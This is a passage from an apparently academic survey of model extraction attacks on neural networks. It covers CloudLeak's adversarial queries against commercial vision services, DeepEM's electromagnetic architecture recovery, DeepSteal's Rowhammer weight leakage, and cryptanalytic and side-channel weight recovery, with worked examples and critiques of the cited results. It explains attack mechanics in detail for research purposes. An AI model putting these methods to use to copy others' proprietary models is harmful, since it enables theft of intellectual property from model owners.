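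Yu and colleagues designed a method for this called FeatureFool. It uses the substitute's features $\varphi(x)$, which are the outputs of one of its inner layers for image $x$. The attacker chooses a source image $x$ and a guide image $x_t$ from another class, then looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$d(x', x) + \lambda \max\!\big(D(\varphi(x'), \varphi(x_t)) - D(\varphi(x'), \varphi(x)) + M,\ 0\big).$$

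$d$ measures the difference between two images, $D$ the difference between two sets of features, and $\lambda$ the relative weight of the two terms. The $d$ term keeps the altered image looking like the source. The other term moves its features towards the guide's, because a network usually gives the same label to images with similar features. This term is zero once the features are closer to the guide than to the source by at least the margin $M$. If $M$ is 0.5 and the feature distances are 3 to the guide and 4 to the source, the term is $\max(3 - 4 + 0.5,\ 0) = 0$. If the distances are swapped, it is 1.5. The margin therefore controls how far the altered image moves into the other class.

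The whole attack repeats these steps:

1. The attacker takes a public network with pre-trained weights as the substitute.
2. They collect a random batch of images related to the victim's task.
3. They alter each image with FeatureFool, using the current substitute.
4. They send the altered images to the victim and record the answers.
5. They retrain the last few layers of the substitute on these answers, leave the earlier layers unchanged, and return to step 2 with new images.

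Jacobian-based augmentation, by contrast, moves every input by a fixed step and reuses the old inputs in each round.

Using the pre-trained layers is an example of transfer learning, in which a network uses for one task what it learned on another. These layers already detect edges, textures and shapes, so the substitute only has to learn from the victim's answers how these features relate to the victim's classes.

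### CloudLeak on commercial services

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on four services whose architectures they did not know. They trained two of the victim models themselves by uploading data to Microsoft's service, one to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign and the other 102 kinds of flower. The other two were ready-made, a filter for offensive images from Clarifai and an emotion recogniser from Face++. The table gives accuracy for the largest query budget in each main test. The Carlini–Wagner method is an older way of making adversarial examples that also lets the attacker control how confidently the substitute misclassifies them.

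| Victim's task | Queries | Cost | Victim | Random images | Carlini–Wagner | FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 70.03% | 74.94% | 76.05% |
| Flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 79.22% | 89.20% | 88.14% |
| Offensive images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 76.10% | 89.70% | 91.60% |
| Emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 58.10% | 71.19% | 70.76% |

The FeatureFool substitutes came within 2.6 percentage points of the victims' accuracy and cost less than eight dollars each. They were 6 to 15.5 points more accurate than substitutes trained on the same number of unaltered images. But FeatureFool may not be essential. The Carlini–Wagner method did slightly better on flowers and emotions, perhaps because it changed the images less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that large changes can "pollute" the training set and lower the substitute's accuracy.

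They also say the advantage of adversarial examples shrinks as the number of queries grows. For traffic signs, it fell from 21.6 percentage points at 1,290 queries to 6.0 at 2,150. But for flowers it grew from 5.6 points at the smallest budget to 8.9 at the largest, and for offensive images from 11.1 to 15.5. The budgets were too small to show where the advantage would disappear.

Two other victim models gave similar results. A face recogniser on IBM's service was 84.94% accurate, and the substitute reached 83.73% with 3,320 queries. A flower classifier on Google's service was 89.22% accurate, and the substitute reached 88.14% with 2,550 FeatureFool queries. Training on random images gave only 60.10% on Google's service but 79.22% on Microsoft's, although the flower data and the type of substitute were the same. Yu and colleagues do not explain this difference, so the large advantage of adversarial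 examples in the Google test may be partly due to an unusually low random-image baseline.

The improvement over earlier adversarial queries was smaller. On Microsoft's flower classifier, Jacobian-based augmentation reached 81.76% accuracy with 2,550 queries, and CloudLeak needed about 2,000 to match it. Both attacks started from the same pre-trained substitute, so much of CloudLeak's efficiency seems to come from the pre-trained weights and from images that suit the task. For the emotion recogniser, the attacker used 4,900 photographs of the same seven expressions that the victim classified, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had assumed an attacker who might not know what the victim's classes meant.

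Yu and colleagues report accuracy in detail but give no separate figures for fidelity or transfer attacks. Their results are therefore most relevant to an attacker who wants the service without paying for it.

### DeepEM

In 2020, Yu, Ma and colleagues presented DeepEM, which combines this kind of training with a side channel. Three of them had also worked on CloudLeak. According to Joud and colleagues, the attacker first recovers the victim's architecture from electromagnetic traces, then makes adversarial examples, sends them to the victim, and trains a substitute with the recovered architecture on the victim's predictions.

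The victim is a binarised neural network, in which weights and the values passing between layers are limited to +1 and −1. This saves memory and replaces multiplication with a much simpler operation, because the product of two such values is +1 if they match and −1 if they do not. For $n$ pairs with $m$ matches, the sum of the products is

$$m - (n - m) = 2m - n.$$

The inputs (+1, −1, +1, +1) and weights (+1, +1, −1, +1) match in two places out of four, so the sum of their products is $2 \times 2 - 4 = 0$. A chip can compute this sum just by comparing bits and counting matches. Networks with these two-valued inputs and weights suit small devices, although they usually lose some accuracy.

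In DeepEM, the victim ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, the victim classified CIFAR-10 images. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI* (2025), add that the tests included the convolutional networks LeNet and AlexNet, and that the DeepEM researchers designed the FPGA accelerator themselves.

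DeepEM works out a network's architecture from electromagnetic traces, as Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*. The attacker first identifies the layer types from visible patterns in the traces, a technique known as simple electromagnetic analysis, and then uses them to work out the remaining settings. Different filters can require nearly the same number of operations and so leave similar traces. DeepEM therefore considers only filters 1, 3, 5 or 7 values wide and assumes that every convolutional layer uses the same size. For a network with six convolutional layers, this assumption leaves four combinations of filter sizes instead of $4^6 = 4{,}096$.

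The restriction makes the attack feasible, but it also prevents DeepEM from recovering every architecture. The original AlexNet breaks the assumption of a single filter size because its filters are 11, 5 and 3 values wide. The version in DeepEM's tests may have been simpler, since the original was designed for images much larger than those in CIFAR-10. Gupta and colleagues also point out that DeepEM guesses several settings, so it can produce more than one candidate. The attacker could train them all or use adversarial images to tell them apart, as Shukla and colleagues did with public networks.

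Horváth and colleagues tested how an unusual filter shape affects the traces. On a 224 by 224 image, a 1 by 4 filter needs 198,016 multiplications and a 2 by 2 filter needs 198,916, less than half a percent more. Their traces from a commercial accelerator looked very similar, and an attacker who expected a square filter could easily pick the wrong shape. But the traces differed slightly in length, so an attacker who had recorded both shapes beforehand could distinguish them. Traces for 3 by 4 and 4 by 3 filters on a 28 by 28 image were also distinguishable, even though the two filters need exactly the same number of multiplications. An attacker who records more examples can therefore include more unusual designs in the candidate set.

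DeepEM's training stage works on the same principle as CloudLeak. Gupta and colleagues call it a margin-based adversarial attack, meaning it looks for inputs close to the decision boundary. They describe DeepEM as recovering both structure and weights, but training on the victim's answers produces a network that behaves like the victim but may not have the same weights.

The reviews give little evidence of how good these substitutes are. Gupta and colleagues say only that the substitutes had "good accuracy". Joud and colleagues give no accuracy figure or query budget. Neither group mentions a control experiment in which the attacker trained a different architecture on the same answers. DeepEM is therefore good evidence that the two halves can work together on one device, but these accounts do not show that the leaked architecture improved the substitute or reduced the number of queries.

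The number of queries may also matter less in DeepEM's setting, where the attacker often has the device and can query it for free. If the device takes 10 milliseconds per image, a million queries take less than three hours. Adversarial examples help most when queries are expensive, as on the commercial services that CloudLeak attacked.

Two later attacks recover a network's architecture. Gupta and colleagues attack NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has published and uses in some of its devices. They criticise DeepEM for using a custom accelerator, which makes it unclear whether that attack would work on ordinary products. NVDLA processes several operations in parallel while an operating system runs alongside. They used power traces from a LeNet victim to recover settings such as filter size and stride with more than 95% accuracy. ModelSpy, the attack by Xiao and colleagues, recovers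 the architectures of much larger networks from several metres away. Neither attack recovers the weights, so an attacker who wanted a working copy would still need a training stage like DeepEM's.

### What the right architecture adds

If a side-channel leak reveals the victim's architecture, the attacker can build a substitute able, in principle, to represent the victim's boundary exactly. Without the leak, the attacker might use a substitute that is too simple to match the boundary, however well the queries are chosen. For example, if the boundary is a circle and the substitute can only represent straight lines, fitting each new answer corrects one part of the line and makes another part worse.

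A sufficiently large standard network usually prevents it too. Yu and colleagues compared several substitutes for each commercial service, and AlexNet, the simplest, was always the least accurate, behind VGG-19 and ResNet-50. For emotion recognition, the best choice was VGGFace, a network pre-trained to recognise faces. Like Orekondy and colleagues, they recommend a complex network, but preferably one already trained on a related task. Their substitutes' accuracy was already within 2.6 percentage points of the victims', so a leak could have improved it only a little. A leak might have helped more with fidelity or transfer, which they did not measure in the same detail.

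Using the correct architecture can even put the attacker at a disadvantage. CloudLeak retrained only the last layers of public networks because those networks came with useful weights. If a leak reveals a company's own design, or a binarised network made for one chip, there may be no public weights for it. The attacker then has to train every layer, which normally takes far more data. A standard network with good starting weights might be a better substitute than an exact copy of the architecture with random ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that attackers could pre-train a network on related data before the first query. This would also work for a leaked architecture, and it adds computing time but no queries.

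Small errors in the leaked architecture are probably tolerable if the attacker trains the substitute on the victim's answers to queries. Horváth and colleagues warn that a wrong filter shape can ruin later steps and leave the attacker with a network that doesn't work. The risk is serious when those steps read the victim's weights from the side channel, because each weight must go in the right place. But if the attacker trains the substitute instead, its weights can adapt to a filter that is slightly too wide, as Hu and colleagues assumed when they chose at random among dimensions that fitted their measurements.

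### Wrong early boundaries

Early on, the substitute has been trained on few of the victim's answers, so its boundary may be far from the victim's. Suppose the victim labels an input "cat" whenever $x_2 > 1$, but the substitute does so whenever $x_1 > 1$. Both correctly label $(3, 3)$ "cat". To make an adversarial example, the attacker reduces $x_1$ until the substitute's label changes, for instance at $(0.9, 3)$. The victim still labels this input "cat", which reveals the substitute's mistake. But the new input is exactly as far from the victim's boundary as the old one, so it gives little idea of where that boundary is.

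More generally, let $\theta$ be the angle between the $w$ of the substitute and that of the victim. If an input is a distance $d$ from the victim's boundary, the attacker who follows the substitute has to move it by

$$\frac{d}{\cos\theta}$$

to reach that boundary. At 60 degrees, the attacker has to move twice as far as necessary. At 90 degrees, as in the example, they never get there. The same geometry explains why transfer attacks need a substitute whose boundary runs in a similar direction to the victim's, and why a leaked architecture is of no use for this until the attacker has trained it reasonably well.

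CloudLeak's traffic-sign results are consistent with this difficulty. With 430 queries, or ten per class, every method produced a substitute with less than 16% accuracy, and FeatureFool's was less than six percentage points more accurate than one trained on random images. With 1,290 queries, the gap was nearly 22 points. Adversarial examples apparently don't help much until the substitute has a usable decision boundary. A sensible attacker would use ordinary images for the first queries and continue to mix in new ones, so that the substitute also learns about regions the earlier queries missed.

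### Hard labels

The value of a query near the boundary depends on what the victim returns. In the linear example, suppose the victim converts its score into a probability for "cat" with the usual function for two classes:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \cdot x + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The inputs $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ produce probabilities of 0.018, 0.269 and 0.953, from which the attacker can calculate scores of −4, −1 and 3. The score at $(0, 0)$ is $b$, so $b = -4$, and the differences between successive scores give $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 4$. The attacker has recovered the whole classifier from three queries, none of which had to be close to the boundary.

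Querying near the boundary matters more when the victim rounds its probabilities. If the victim returns only two decimal places, these three inputs still give a good estimate, with $b \approx -3.9$, $w_1 \approx 2.9$ and $w_2 \approx 3.9$. But an input with a score of 10 has a probability of 0.99995, which rounds to 1.00, so the attacker learns only that the score is large.

When the victim returns hard labels, meaning only the predicted class, the attacker can find the decision boundary only by noticing where the label changes. The choice of inputs therefore matters more than it does with confidence scores. But choosing inputs well requires a good substitute, and the substitute improves more slowly with hard labels. All the commercial services in CloudLeak returned confidence scores, and Yu and colleagues did not report a separate test without them. Their query budgets may therefore be too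 low for a service that returns only hard labels.

### Victims trained to resist adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the owner makes adversarial examples for their own network, adds them to the training set with the correct labels and trains the network again. This moves the decision boundary further from ordinary inputs, so small changes no longer cross it. It might also hinder extraction.

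Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found the opposite. They trained victims on CIFAR-10, MNIST digits and house numbers, some ordinarily and some adversarially. They then attacked them with the Knockoff Nets method, which trains a substitute on unrelated images labelled with the victim's probabilities. For house numbers, the victims were 34-layer ResNets and the substitutes were VGG-16 networks. In the table, which compares the substitutes' accuracy, strength is the largest change to any pixel in the owner's adversarial examples. Projected gradient descent is a version of the fast gradient sign method that takes several steps.

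| Victim's training | Strength | Victim | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 96.14% | 57.17% | 71.65% | 84.29% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.10 | 96.41% | 62.91% | 78.12% | 86.36% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.15 | 96.37% | 61.48% | 75.52% | 84.07% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.05 | 96.40% | 63.09% | 75.21% | 86.76% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.10 | 96.47% | 65.39% | 76.26% | 85.72% |

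Adversarial training made the victims easier to copy, especially with few queries. At 15,000 queries, the best substitute for an adversarially trained victim was 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the substitute for the ordinary victim. At 50,000 queries, the largest advantage was 2.5 points, and one adversarially trained victim was slightly harder to copy. Fidelity was usually less than one point above accuracy. Across all three datasets, Khaled and colleagues report up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity with less than three quarters of the queries.

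Khaled and colleagues also found that substitutes of adversarially trained victims resisted adversarial examples about as well as the victims did. Robustness may pass to the substitute through the victim's answers, but they say the result is partly because adversarial examples made for the victim are less effective against the substitute. If they tested the substitutes only on such examples, the substitutes might be much less robust to examples made directly against them.

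Khaled and colleagues did not test adversarial queries, hard labels or a substitute with the victim's architecture, so their findings may not carry over to an attack like DeepEM. In the linear example, changing each value by at most $\varepsilon$ can change the score by at most $\varepsilon(|w_1| + |w_2|) = 7\varepsilon$. The original substitute, with $b = -10$, gives $(4, 2)$ a score of 10, so a change of 1.5 per value is enough to change its answer to "dog". The victim gives the same input a score of 16, so changing its answer would take about 2.3 per value. An adversarially trained victim is similar, because its boundary is further from the input than an ordinary substitute's.

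The victim would therefore return the original label for many early adversarial queries. Training on these labels would still be useful, because it would act as adversarial training for the substitute and move its boundary outwards towards the victim's. To get queries close to the victim's boundary, however, the attacker would have to change the images more, which Yu and colleagues say can pollute the training set. Even a perfect copy would be of limited use for a transfer attack, since the small changes that fail against the victim would also fail against the copy.

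## Using leaked information about the weights

DeepSniffer and DeepEM recover a network's architecture but not its weights, so the attacker must set all of them by training. Other attacks also obtain some or all of the weights. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) cites the Hermes attack as an example of a complete leak. In that attack, the attacker monitors the connection between a computer and its GPU, which carries the model unencrypted. The intercepted data contains the whole model, so the attacker needs no queries or training.

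Most leaks are only partial. The attacker can then use the leaked information to guide training, or try to calculate the exact weights.

### From leaked bits to an interval

DeepSteal attacks image classifiers that store each weight as an 8-bit integer. When a program accesses one row of a memory chip very often, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and whether a bit flips depends on the bits stored around it. DeepSteal uses this effect, called Rowhammer, to infer bits of the victim's weights from flips in the attacker's own memory.

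The attacker must run a program on the victim's machine and already know the architecture. The leaked bits are scattered across the weights, and some are much more useful than others. In the usual format for signed integers, the leading bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 83 is stored as 01010011, because 64 + 16 + 2 + 1 = 83. The table shows what the attacker learns about this weight as more of its leading bits leak.

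| Leaked bits | Possible values | Mean of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 127 | 63.5 |
| 01 | 64 to 127 | 95.5 |
| 010 | 64 to 95 | 79.5 |
| 0101 | 80 to 95 | 87.5 |
| 01010011 | 83 | 83 |

Each additional leading bit that leaks halves the number of possible values. The last bit alone would show only whether the weight is odd or even, which leaves 128 values spread over the whole range. DeepSteal therefore uses a bit only if all the bits before it have also leaked.

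### Training inside the intervals

The attacker then trains a substitute with the victim's architecture. If all eight bits of a weight have leaked, the attacker sets it to the exact value and never changes it. If only leading bits have leaked, the weight starts at the mean of its interval. All other weights start at random values. The training loss is

$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(y_i, f(x_i; W)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\lVert W^l - W^l_{\text{mean}} \big\rVert.$$

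The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, $W^l$ contains the weights of layer $l$, $W^l_{\text{mean}}$ contains the means of their intervals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to partially leaked weights.

Suppose the attacker knows that the example weight begins with 010. The weight starts at 79.5. If it were the only weight in its layer, moving it to 90 would add $10.5\lambda$ to the loss, so training would move it there only if the cross-entropy fell by more than that. If a training step took the weight to 100, the attacker would reset it to 95, the upper end of the interval.

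The true weight can be anywhere in the interval, and the mean is only a reasonable guess. In the example, the mean moves slightly further from the true weight of 83 when the fourth bit leaks. The attacker therefore drops the penalty and the limits for about the last 40 iterations and makes only small adjustments.

The labels $y_i$ come from data that the attacker holds. Rakin and colleagues assume that about 8% of the victim's training images are public, with their correct labels, which means 4,096 images for CIFAR-10. The victim has to process inputs while its memory leaks, but the attacker never sees its answers and doesn't need them. DeepSteal is therefore a hybrid attack but not a query attack, and limiting the number of queries or hiding the probabilities would not affect its training stage. Because the attacker trains on correct labels instead of the victim's answers, it can learn about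 the victim's mistakes only from the leaked bits and from having some of the victim's training data.

### What the leaked bits add

As a control, Rakin and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same images without any leaked bits. The accounts of DeepEM include no such control. The table gives results for two CIFAR-10 victims after 4,000 rounds of the memory attack. The last column is the victim's accuracy on adversarial examples made on the substitute, so a lower figure means a stronger transfer attack. Each colour value in these examples could differ from the original by up to 0.031.

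| Victim | What the attacker knows | Substitute's accuracy | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Architecture only | 72.68% | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| ResNet-18 | Also most leading bits | 88.65% | 90.60% | 2.21% |
| ResNet-18 | Also the usable lower bits | 89.15% | 90.64% | 1.89% |
| ResNet-18 | Everything (white box) | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-11 | Architecture only | 70.90% | 71.52% | 62.08% |
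| VGG-11 | Also most leading bits | 79.84% | 80.42% | 26.44% |
| VGG-11 | Also the usable lower bits | 84.67% | 86.55% | 17.20% |
| VGG-11 | Everything (white box) | 89.96% | 100% | 4.63% |

The leading bit, which gives only the sign of a weight, had leaked for about 90% of the weights. These leaked bits make up 11% to 12% of all bits. For ResNet-18, the signs raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and made the transfer attack almost as strong as one with full access to the victim. The lower bits added very little, although 55% to 63% of the weights in each layer had leaked completely. Results for ResNet-34 were similar, but the lower bits mattered more for VGG-11.

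An incomplete leak was much less useful. After 1,500 rounds, the leading bits raised the accuracy of the ResNet-18 substitute to only 77.0%, and the victim still classified 54.8% of the adversarial examples correctly. The full 4,000 rounds took 10.4 days for the leading bits or 17.3 days for all bits. Rakin and colleagues measured how quickly bits leaked on ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, and seem to have applied the same rates to the other networks. VGG-11 has 132 million parameters, so a real attack on it might take considerably longer.

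For a ResNeXt-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the leaked bits raised the substitute's accuracy from 32.81% to 59.8%, compared with the victim's 69.7%, and its fidelity reached 64.11%. The transfer attack reduced the victim's accuracy to 6.61%, compared with 42.7% without the leaked bits. For a traffic-sign classifier, the architecture and 2,656 labelled images were enough to train a substitute to 98.67% accuracy, so the leaked bits could hardly improve it. The bits strengthened the transfer attack, but the victim still classified 43.5% of the adversarial examples correctly, compared with 4.32% in a white-box attack.

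An attacker who wants only accuracy may not need the leaked bits. For another CIFAR-10 network, Rakin and colleagues cite a substitute that Jagielski and colleagues trained with MixMatch, which combines several techniques for learning from limited data. It reached 93.2% accuracy and 93.9% fidelity, while DeepSteal reached 90.35% and 91.82%. Rakin and colleagues note that an attacker could combine the two methods. The leaked bits have a clearer advantage in transfer attacks.

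Attackers can also use faults against small devices. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Hector and colleagues (2023) that recovered some weight bits from faults and inferred the remaining weights by constrained training, much as DeepSteal does. The attacker must have full control of an open device to find where the weights are stored, and the most complex network attacked had only three convolutional layers and a final linear layer.

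### Solving for the weights

Cryptanalytic extraction calculates the weights from the inputs at which ReLU neurons switch on or off. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)$ switches where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. Each such input, called a critical point, gives the attacker one equation for the neuron's weights.

Take a neuron that computes $\max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2 - 2)$, and suppose the attacker has found two of its critical points, $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 4)$. The attacker sets the unknown first weight to 1, calls the second weight $a$ and the bias $c$, and solves

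$$1 + 0a + c = 0, \qquad 3 + 4a + c = 0.$$

The solution is $c = -1$ and $a = -0.5$, so the recovered neuron is $\max(0,\ x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 1)$. Its weights and bias are half the true values, but larger weights in the next layer can compensate. The sign remains unknown because the neuron $\max(0,\ -x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1)$ has exactly the same critical points, though it is on wherever the true neuron is off. At $(2, 0)$, the neuron with the correct sign outputs 1 and the one with the wrong sign outputs 0.

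A neuron with $n$ inputs has $n$ unknowns once the attacker has fixed one weight, so $n$ suitable critical points are enough to solve for them. After recovering every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's outputs for any input, treat them as known inputs to the second layer, and continue through the network.

Finding the critical points is relatively easy if the victim returns its logits with high precision. Along a straight line between two inputs, the logits change at a constant rate until a neuron switches, when the rate jumps. The signs were harder to find. Early attacks tried every combination, which takes $2^m$ attempts for a layer with $m$ neurons, but a 2024 attack found them in a feasible number of steps.

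### Hard labels and deep networks

An attacker who receives only hard labels cannot measure how quickly the logits change. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) instead look for critical points on the decision boundary, which is flat until a neuron switches on or off and usually bends where one does. The attacker finds a point where the label changes, follows the boundary until it bends, and uses the bend as a critical point.

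Carlini and colleagues report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Their attack's query count and computing time are polynomial in the size of the network, whereas the previous hard-label attack would have needed about $2^{256}$ steps. According to Coqueret and colleagues, however, the experiment left out the last layer and assumed, for each new layer, that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. Ito and colleagues add that, for trained networks, the sign recovery used the network's internal values instead of queries.

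Deeper networks cause several difficulties. Some neurons are on for almost every input, so the attacker hardly ever sees them switch. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that even one such neuron can stop the attack, and that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. Other neurons are off for many inputs, and critical points at those inputs give no information about the weights that connect these neurons to the next layer. Pooling layers can also hide a switch. If a max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of four values, a neuron that produces one of the smaller values can switch without bending the decision boundary.

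Work from 2026 has removed some of these obstacles. Ito and colleagues recover signs using boundary points the attacker has already collected, so their method often needs no further queries. With 50 such points per neuron, it found 506 of 510 signs in a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Their complete attack worked on much smaller networks, and they measured its fidelity on random inputs, not images. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also finds signs more reliably and avoids trying every combination. All these attacks normally assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which a side channel could reveal. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) present attacks intended to work without that assumption.

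### Isolating the layers with a side channel

Coqueret and colleagues use a side channel to avoid searching the whole network's decision boundary. While a microcontroller computes a neuron's ReLU, its electromagnetic emissions differ slightly depending on whether the neuron is on or off. A clustering algorithm sorts recordings of these emissions into two groups, so the attacker can tell whether a neuron is in the same state for two inputs without first training on a similar device.

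This makes it possible to find the critical points of one chosen neuron by binary search:

1. The attacker tries random inputs until two of them put the neuron in different states.
2. They test the point halfway between these two inputs.
3. They keep the half in which the neuron switches, and repeat step 2 until the two ends almost coincide.

Each test halves the distance. In the experiments, finding a critical point took about 40 tests, which reduce the distance by a factor of about a trillion. The attacker then solves the equations for that neuron and moves on to the next. Since each critical point belongs to a known neuron in a known layer, the attacker can treat a deep network as a series of one-layer problems.

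The side channel also makes the signs easier to find. A layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ possible combinations of signs, but the attacker can compare traces to work out which neurons are in the same state, which leaves two options for the whole layer. The wrong option makes the equations of the next layer inconsistent, so the attacker keeps the one with the smaller error. If a neuron is practically always off, the attacker sets its output to zero. If it is practically always on, it acts as a linear function, and the attacker recovers its weights together with those of a neuron in the next layer.

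The last layer has no ReLU and therefore no critical points, so Coqueret and colleagues train it on the hard labels that the victim returned for the earlier queries, instead of calculating it like the rest of the network. In the results below, the first three victims are fully connected, and the last is a very small version of MobileNet, a convolutional network designed for phones.

| Victim | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity |
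|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 2 neurons | 2,059 | 142,000 | 99.5% |
| Hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Hidden layers of 512, 256 and 64 neurons | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet | 5,234 | 397,000 | 88.4% |

Most of the error comes from the trained last layer. When Coqueret and colleagues combined the recovered hidden layers of MobileNet with the victim's true last layer, fidelity rose to 99.56%. Even with the trained last layer, 97.3% to 98.6% of the adversarial examples made using the MobileNet copy fooled the victim. The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower transfer rate.

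For comparison, Coqueret and colleagues trained a network with MobileNet's architecture on the same queries and hard labels, and its fidelity was only 21.1%. This is weak evidence about training in general, because the queries were random inputs, which suit a binary search but not training.

The more serious limitation is that the figures in the table assume an error-free side channel. In tests on 12 neurons, a single trace gave the right answer 85.9% of the time. At that rate, the chance of 40 correct answers in a row is $0.859^{40}$, or about 0.2%, so almost every critical point would be wrong. With 13 traces per test and a majority vote, the success rate rises to 99.9%, and about 96% of the critical points would be correct. The attacker would then need about five million measurements for the small MobileNet and a billion for the network with 935,370 parameters. At 10 milliseconds each,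 these would take about 14 hours and 116 days. The other 4% of points could still spoil the equations. Coqueret and colleagues suggest collecting extra points and solving several subsets, but leave this for future work.

Small errors also accumulate, because the attacker uses each recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next. With 32-bit numbers, the largest error in a MobileNet weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. The attack may be harder on GPUs, which process many neurons at once and mix their emissions.

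### Reading weights from power traces

A side channel could also reveal the weights without a search for critical points. In correlation power analysis, a method from cryptography, the attacker considers every plausible value of one weight. For each value, they calculate the numbers the chip would produce for known inputs and predict the power consumption from the bits in those numbers. They choose the value whose predictions best match the measured power consumption, then move on to the next weight.

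Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, note that earlier attacks of this kind recovered only a few weights, usually from the first layers of small networks. They simulated an attack on complete, trained networks using noise-free measurements. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal the key of AES, a standard cipher, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier exactly.

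Rounding is one reason that measurements can't always distinguish between candidate values for a weight. The networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are further apart the larger they are. For example, 0.5 and about 0.5005 are neighbouring candidates. If the input is 1 and the chip adds the product to a running sum of 8, the exact results are 8.5 and about 8.5005. But numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart in this format, so both results round to 8.5, and no measurement of this sum can distinguish the two candidates, however precise.

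The other reason is that a classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs, while a cipher keeps its intermediate values as varied as possible. The values in a classifier's deeper layers vary less, so different candidates lead to similar predictions. Qaiss and colleagues found that natural images worked much better than random inputs in these layers, presumably because the images keep the values more varied.

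An approximate copy was far easier to obtain. With 5,000 traces, the attacker could build a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original, although some of its weights were wrong. An 11-layer VGG took 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were too few for the 21-layer ResNet-18. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth and depends little on the number of weights. Their evidence for the exact rate comes from a handful of networks, but the increase is steep. A little noise multiplied the number of traces needed by up to 100, and with realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million.

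### Trained approximations and exact copies

DeepSteal uses training to fill the gaps in a leak, while cryptanalytic attacks try to leave no gaps. The table compares what they require.

| | DeepSteal | Hard-label cryptanalysis | Divide and conquer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channel | Bits of the weights in memory | None | State of each neuron |
| Victim's answers | Not needed | Hard labels | Hard labels, for the last layer |
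| Labelled data | About 8% of the training set | None | None |
| Largest victim, in parameters | 132 million | 0.9 million | 1.7 million |
| Main limit on size | Time to leak enough bits | Depth and unusual neurons | Number of measurements and growing errors |

If the attacker does not know the lower bits of a weight, training can partly compensate by adjusting the other weights, and the substitute still performs well on the images it was trained for. This is why DeepSteal can handle standard networks with many millions of weights. But its fidelity on CIFAR-10 stayed at 87% to 92%, and even with all the usable bits it did not produce an exact copy.

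Exact recovery requires queries for every weight. In Coqueret and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sent between 39 and 82 queries per parameter. At that rate, ResNet-18 would take roughly 400 to 900 million queries and, given the error rate of their side channel, about 13 times as many measurements. The attacker would also have to keep the errors small through many more layers.

In return, exact recovery of the hidden layers does not depend on having suitable images. A successful copy should also match the victim on unusual inputs, where networks trained on the same data often disagree. The advantage is smaller for transfer attacks. DeepSteal's adversarial examples reduced the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to about 2%, so recovering the remaining bits would add little to such an attack.

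## Transformers and language models

Nearly all the networks attacked so far have been image classifiers built from convolutional layers. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which have a different structure and can have billions of weights. Attackers have used side channels to recognise known transformer designs, but they can copy a language model's abilities from its answers without knowing its design.

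### Repeated blocks

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. It represents each token as a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the embedding width, also called the hidden width. These lists pass through $L$ layers, or blocks, with the same structure and size but different weights. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens. It divides this work among several heads, each of which handles a share of the $d$ numbers. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately and temporarily expands its list to $d_{\text{ff}}$ numbers, where $d_{\text{ff}}$ is the feed-forward width.

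In the standard design, the large matrices in one block contain

$$4d^2 + 2\,d\,d_{\text{ff}}$$

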